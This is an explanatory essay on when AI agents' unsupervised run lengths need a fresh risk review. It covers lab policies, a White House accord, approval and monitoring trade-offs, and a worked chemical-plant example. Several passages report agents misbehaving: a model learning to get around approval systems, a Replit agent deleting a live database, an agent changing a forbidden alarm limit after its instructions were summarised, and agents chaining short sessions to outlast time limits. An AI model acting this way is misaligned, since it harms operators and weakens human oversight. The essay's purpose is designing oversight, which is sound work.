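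Elapsed time can also trigger a review. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In its notes on past versions, Anthropic (2026) explains that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

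OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a changed deployment if the change is significant enough that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples include releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A longer run could qualify, but only if someone at OpenAI judged that it did. The framework may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers the original version, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

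Anthropic's policy doesn't list a longer run as a trigger either. It comes closest by requiring reports to cover any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If a report describes supervision as a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so the public could learn of a cut in supervision about seven months after it happened.

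OpenAI's experience suggests that a longer run should be enough by itself to trigger a new risk assessment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It now says that evaluations are most useful when they match the length of real runs. The model was also new, so OpenAI's account can't show how much of the problem came from length, but testing the model only on short tasks would have missed these failures.

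### The White House accord and government guidance

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

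| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

Nothing says when the auditors must finish. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

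CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls should keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is relevant to agents. But the published commitments don't mention the length of unsupervised runs. They also apply only to the six signatories, so a chemical plant that rents an agent from one of them has no duties under the accord. An auditor could still usefully ask how a developer decides to lengthen its own agents' runs.

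Other US policy also focuses on new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an order that set up voluntary government review of new models' cybersecurity implications before release. Singapore's 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI specifically covers agents. Weber and Taneja consider such frameworks too high-level because they don't specify what evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy.

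### Approvals, monitoring or gates

People who want tighter control of agents disagree about where to apply it. The most cautious option is for a person to approve every action. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions an hour, or 360 in a 12-hour run. At 20 seconds each, the approvals take a person two hours, spread across the whole night. If that person takes five minutes on average to respond, the agent waits a total of 30 hours and can't finish the work overnight.

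Approvals also provide less protection than they appear to. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, and a tired reviewer will probably approve more. OpenAI adds that each step in a sequence can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. It warns that a model that works well over long periods can learn what an approval system misses and use that to get around it.

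Anthropic prefers monitoring with the power to intervene. In its study of Claude Code, it argued that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic also aims to log all critical activity in its own AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything." Monitoring doesn't slow the agent down, and one person can watch several runs.

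Monitoring works only if the monitor notices the problem and can act before the harm is done. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database would have been over before most people had read the log entry. People also miss more the longer they watch. An AI monitor doesn't get tired, but the one in Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of the overreaching actions it was tested on.

A formal gate requires the company to review each extension before it takes effect. If the review takes 40 hours of staff time and the longer run saves five hours of checking a night, the company recovers that time after eight nights. The tradeoff is much worse if the company replaces its model every month and repeats the whole review each time. If the gate requires 40 trial nights, the company would never finish them before the next replacement. A gate also can't respond to errors that occur during an overnight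 run.

These methods work better together than the dispute suggests. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.8%, a 12-hour run would include about three irreversible actions, few enough for a person to approve each one carefully. Monitoring can cover the actions that people have time to reverse. A gate is still needed so that someone decides before the run which actions need approval, which can be monitored, and whether the monitor can keep up for 12 hours.

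### A worked review: from 2 hours to 12

Suppose the chemical plant also has a software agent that plans maintenance. It reads sensor data, drafts work orders and buys spare parts. It can also adjust alarm limits, and it can switch a process from one pump to another if an engineer approves. It works in two-hour runs by day, and an engineer reads its log after each one. The maintenance manager wants it to run from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. (The figures are invented.)

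The request mentions only running time, but the review should check what else would change. The engineer who reads the logs goes home at night, leaving the control-room operator, who has a whole plant to watch. The sensor database stops updating for 40 minutes at 2 a.m. during its backup. And if nobody is there to approve switching pumps, someone will soon propose letting the agent do it without approval.

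The review should identify which of the old assessment's assumptions would fail in a longer run. The old assessment relied on an engineer reading about 60 log entries every two hours. After an overnight run there would be 360, which would take three hours to read at half a minute each, so the engineer would probably skim them. The assessment also assumed that the agent would have its full instructions available. A two-hour run fills about 30% of the text the model can read at once, so the agent would reach the limit in the seventh hour. The program would then replace older text, possibly including the instructions, with a summary, as happened with Summer Yue's email agent. The agent could also mistake old sensor readings for current ones at 2 a.m.

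**Which actions can't be undone?** An engineer can discard a bad work order in the morning, but the supplier accepts cancellations only within four hours of an order. An engineer can also reset an alarm limit, but can't recover a warning that the wrong limit suppressed. A pump started against a closed valve may be damaged within minutes.

**How soon would someone notice an error?** By day, the engineer finds an error after one hour on average and two at most. Overnight, the average is six hours and the maximum is 12. With the parts orders, the engineer finds every mistake from a two-hour run in time to cancel. In a 12-hour run, the engineer finds any mistake from the first eight hours too late. If mistakes are spread evenly, that is two-thirds of them.

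The review should establish what the agent's record covers. The agent has completed 400 runs, or 800 hours, without a reported mishap, but the supplier recently replaced the model, and only 150 of those runs, or 300 hours, used the current one. Engineers caught 14 of the 20 errors that the plant deliberately put in the logs. If they miss real mishaps at the same rate, the 300 hours provide about as much evidence as 210 hours in which every mishap would be caught. No run with the current model lasted more than two hours, so the record contains no evidence about how it performs in hours 3 to 12.

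The plant therefore gathers evidence by replaying 30 past nights with the agent disconnected from all equipment, then running it in shadow for ten live nights. In two of the replays, the agent tries to change an alarm limit it was told to leave alone, after the program has summarised its instructions. A two-hour test could not have found this. The agent's work orders are acceptable on all 40 nights. By the rule of three, that rules out unacceptable orders on more than 7.5% of nights, which is good enough for drafts that an engineer will read but far too weak for controlling pumps. The replays also can't show how the plant would have responded to the agent's actions.

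The maintenance manager wants the extension and the supplier wants to sell more hours, so neither should decide whether to extend the agent's unsupervised run. The plant gives that decision to its process-safety manager, who reports to neither of them. She also asks the night operators, since they would have to deal with any mistakes. A smaller firm could use an engineer from another department.

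She approves part of the request.

| Action | Decision for the night run |
|---|---|
| Reading sensors and drafting work orders | Allowed for 12 hours, using only readings less than ten minutes old |
| Buying parts | Allowed, with the operator checking orders every three hours |
| Changing alarm limits | Not allowed |
| Switching pumps | Not allowed |

The three-hour check leaves at least an hour to cancel a wrong order. The plant removes the agent's overnight access to alarm limits and pumps, so those decisions don't depend on what the agent remembers. During the day, the old two-hour rules still apply. The manager gets most of the benefit, because drafting work orders was most of the night's work.

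**What sends the agent back to two hours?** The safety manager lists the triggers in the approval:

- the supplier changes the model, or the plant changes the agent's instructions or tools
- the agent tries an action outside the approved list
- the operator misses a scheduled check
- engineers miss more than a third of the planted errors in a month
- 60 days pass without a renewal

The return is automatic, but only the safety manager can restore the 12-hour limit. She must also specify how the agent should stop. Cruise's robotaxi made a pedestrian's injuries worse by pulling over, and an agent could likewise cause trouble by stopping halfway through a parts order. It should finish or cancel its current step, start nothing new and leave a note for the operator.

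### Can an agent extend its own run?

An agent can reasonably ask for more time, for example when a job will take three hours and the limit is two. Asking is better than rushing the job, but the reviewer should treat the request as a claim to check. Given how many unchecked to-dos Khan and Kumar K S found, an agent's statement that the work is going well is weak support for an extension. The evidence should come from logs that the agent can't edit.

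An agent should not approve its own extension. The approver must be able to doubt the agent's work, and an agent reviewing itself would bring the same errors to the review. A second copy of the same model is not much more independent. In Shajari's design, software can restore an agent's authority after new evidence arrives, but only up to the ceiling its owner set. That is closer to a pre-authorised change, like those in the FDA's plans for medical software, because a person has already accepted the limit and the conditions for returning to it.

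An agent can harmlessly change its own time limit in a settings file if a person has approved the new number, but permission to edit the file also lets it change the limit without approval. It is safer for a person or a separate program to make the change. The limit should also cover indirect extensions, such as starting a new session when time runs out, scheduling a task for later or handing the job to another agent with a new two-hour limit. Otherwise the agent could continue the work in a chain of short sessions, as the agents on Carlini's compiler did.

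Suppose the maintenance manager tells the agent at 6:55 p.m. to set its own limit to 12 hours because the review is taking too long. The agent should leave the limit at two hours and tell the manager that it is doing so, which approval is missing, and who can give it. It can keep working within that limit and offer to help with the review, for instance by listing the calculations that assume a two-hour run. It should be even more cautious if the instruction comes in an email or a work order, because anyone might have written it.

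Agents will sometimes be wrong about which changes need a review, and people will learn to bypass an agent that argues over routine instructions. The plant can avoid most of these arguments by writing down who may change the limit and giving the agent a way to check for an approval. If someone with access changes the setting without a review, the agent should report this to the safety manager and not use the extra hours until she replies. It shouldn't secretly reverse the change or sabotage the run.

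Emergencies need their own rule because stopping on time can occasionally be more dangerous than continuing. The plant could let the night operator extend a run once, by up to 30 minutes, with a report to the safety manager the next morning. This would be a smaller version of the extra time that European airline captains have. The agent could request the extension, but only the operator could grant it.
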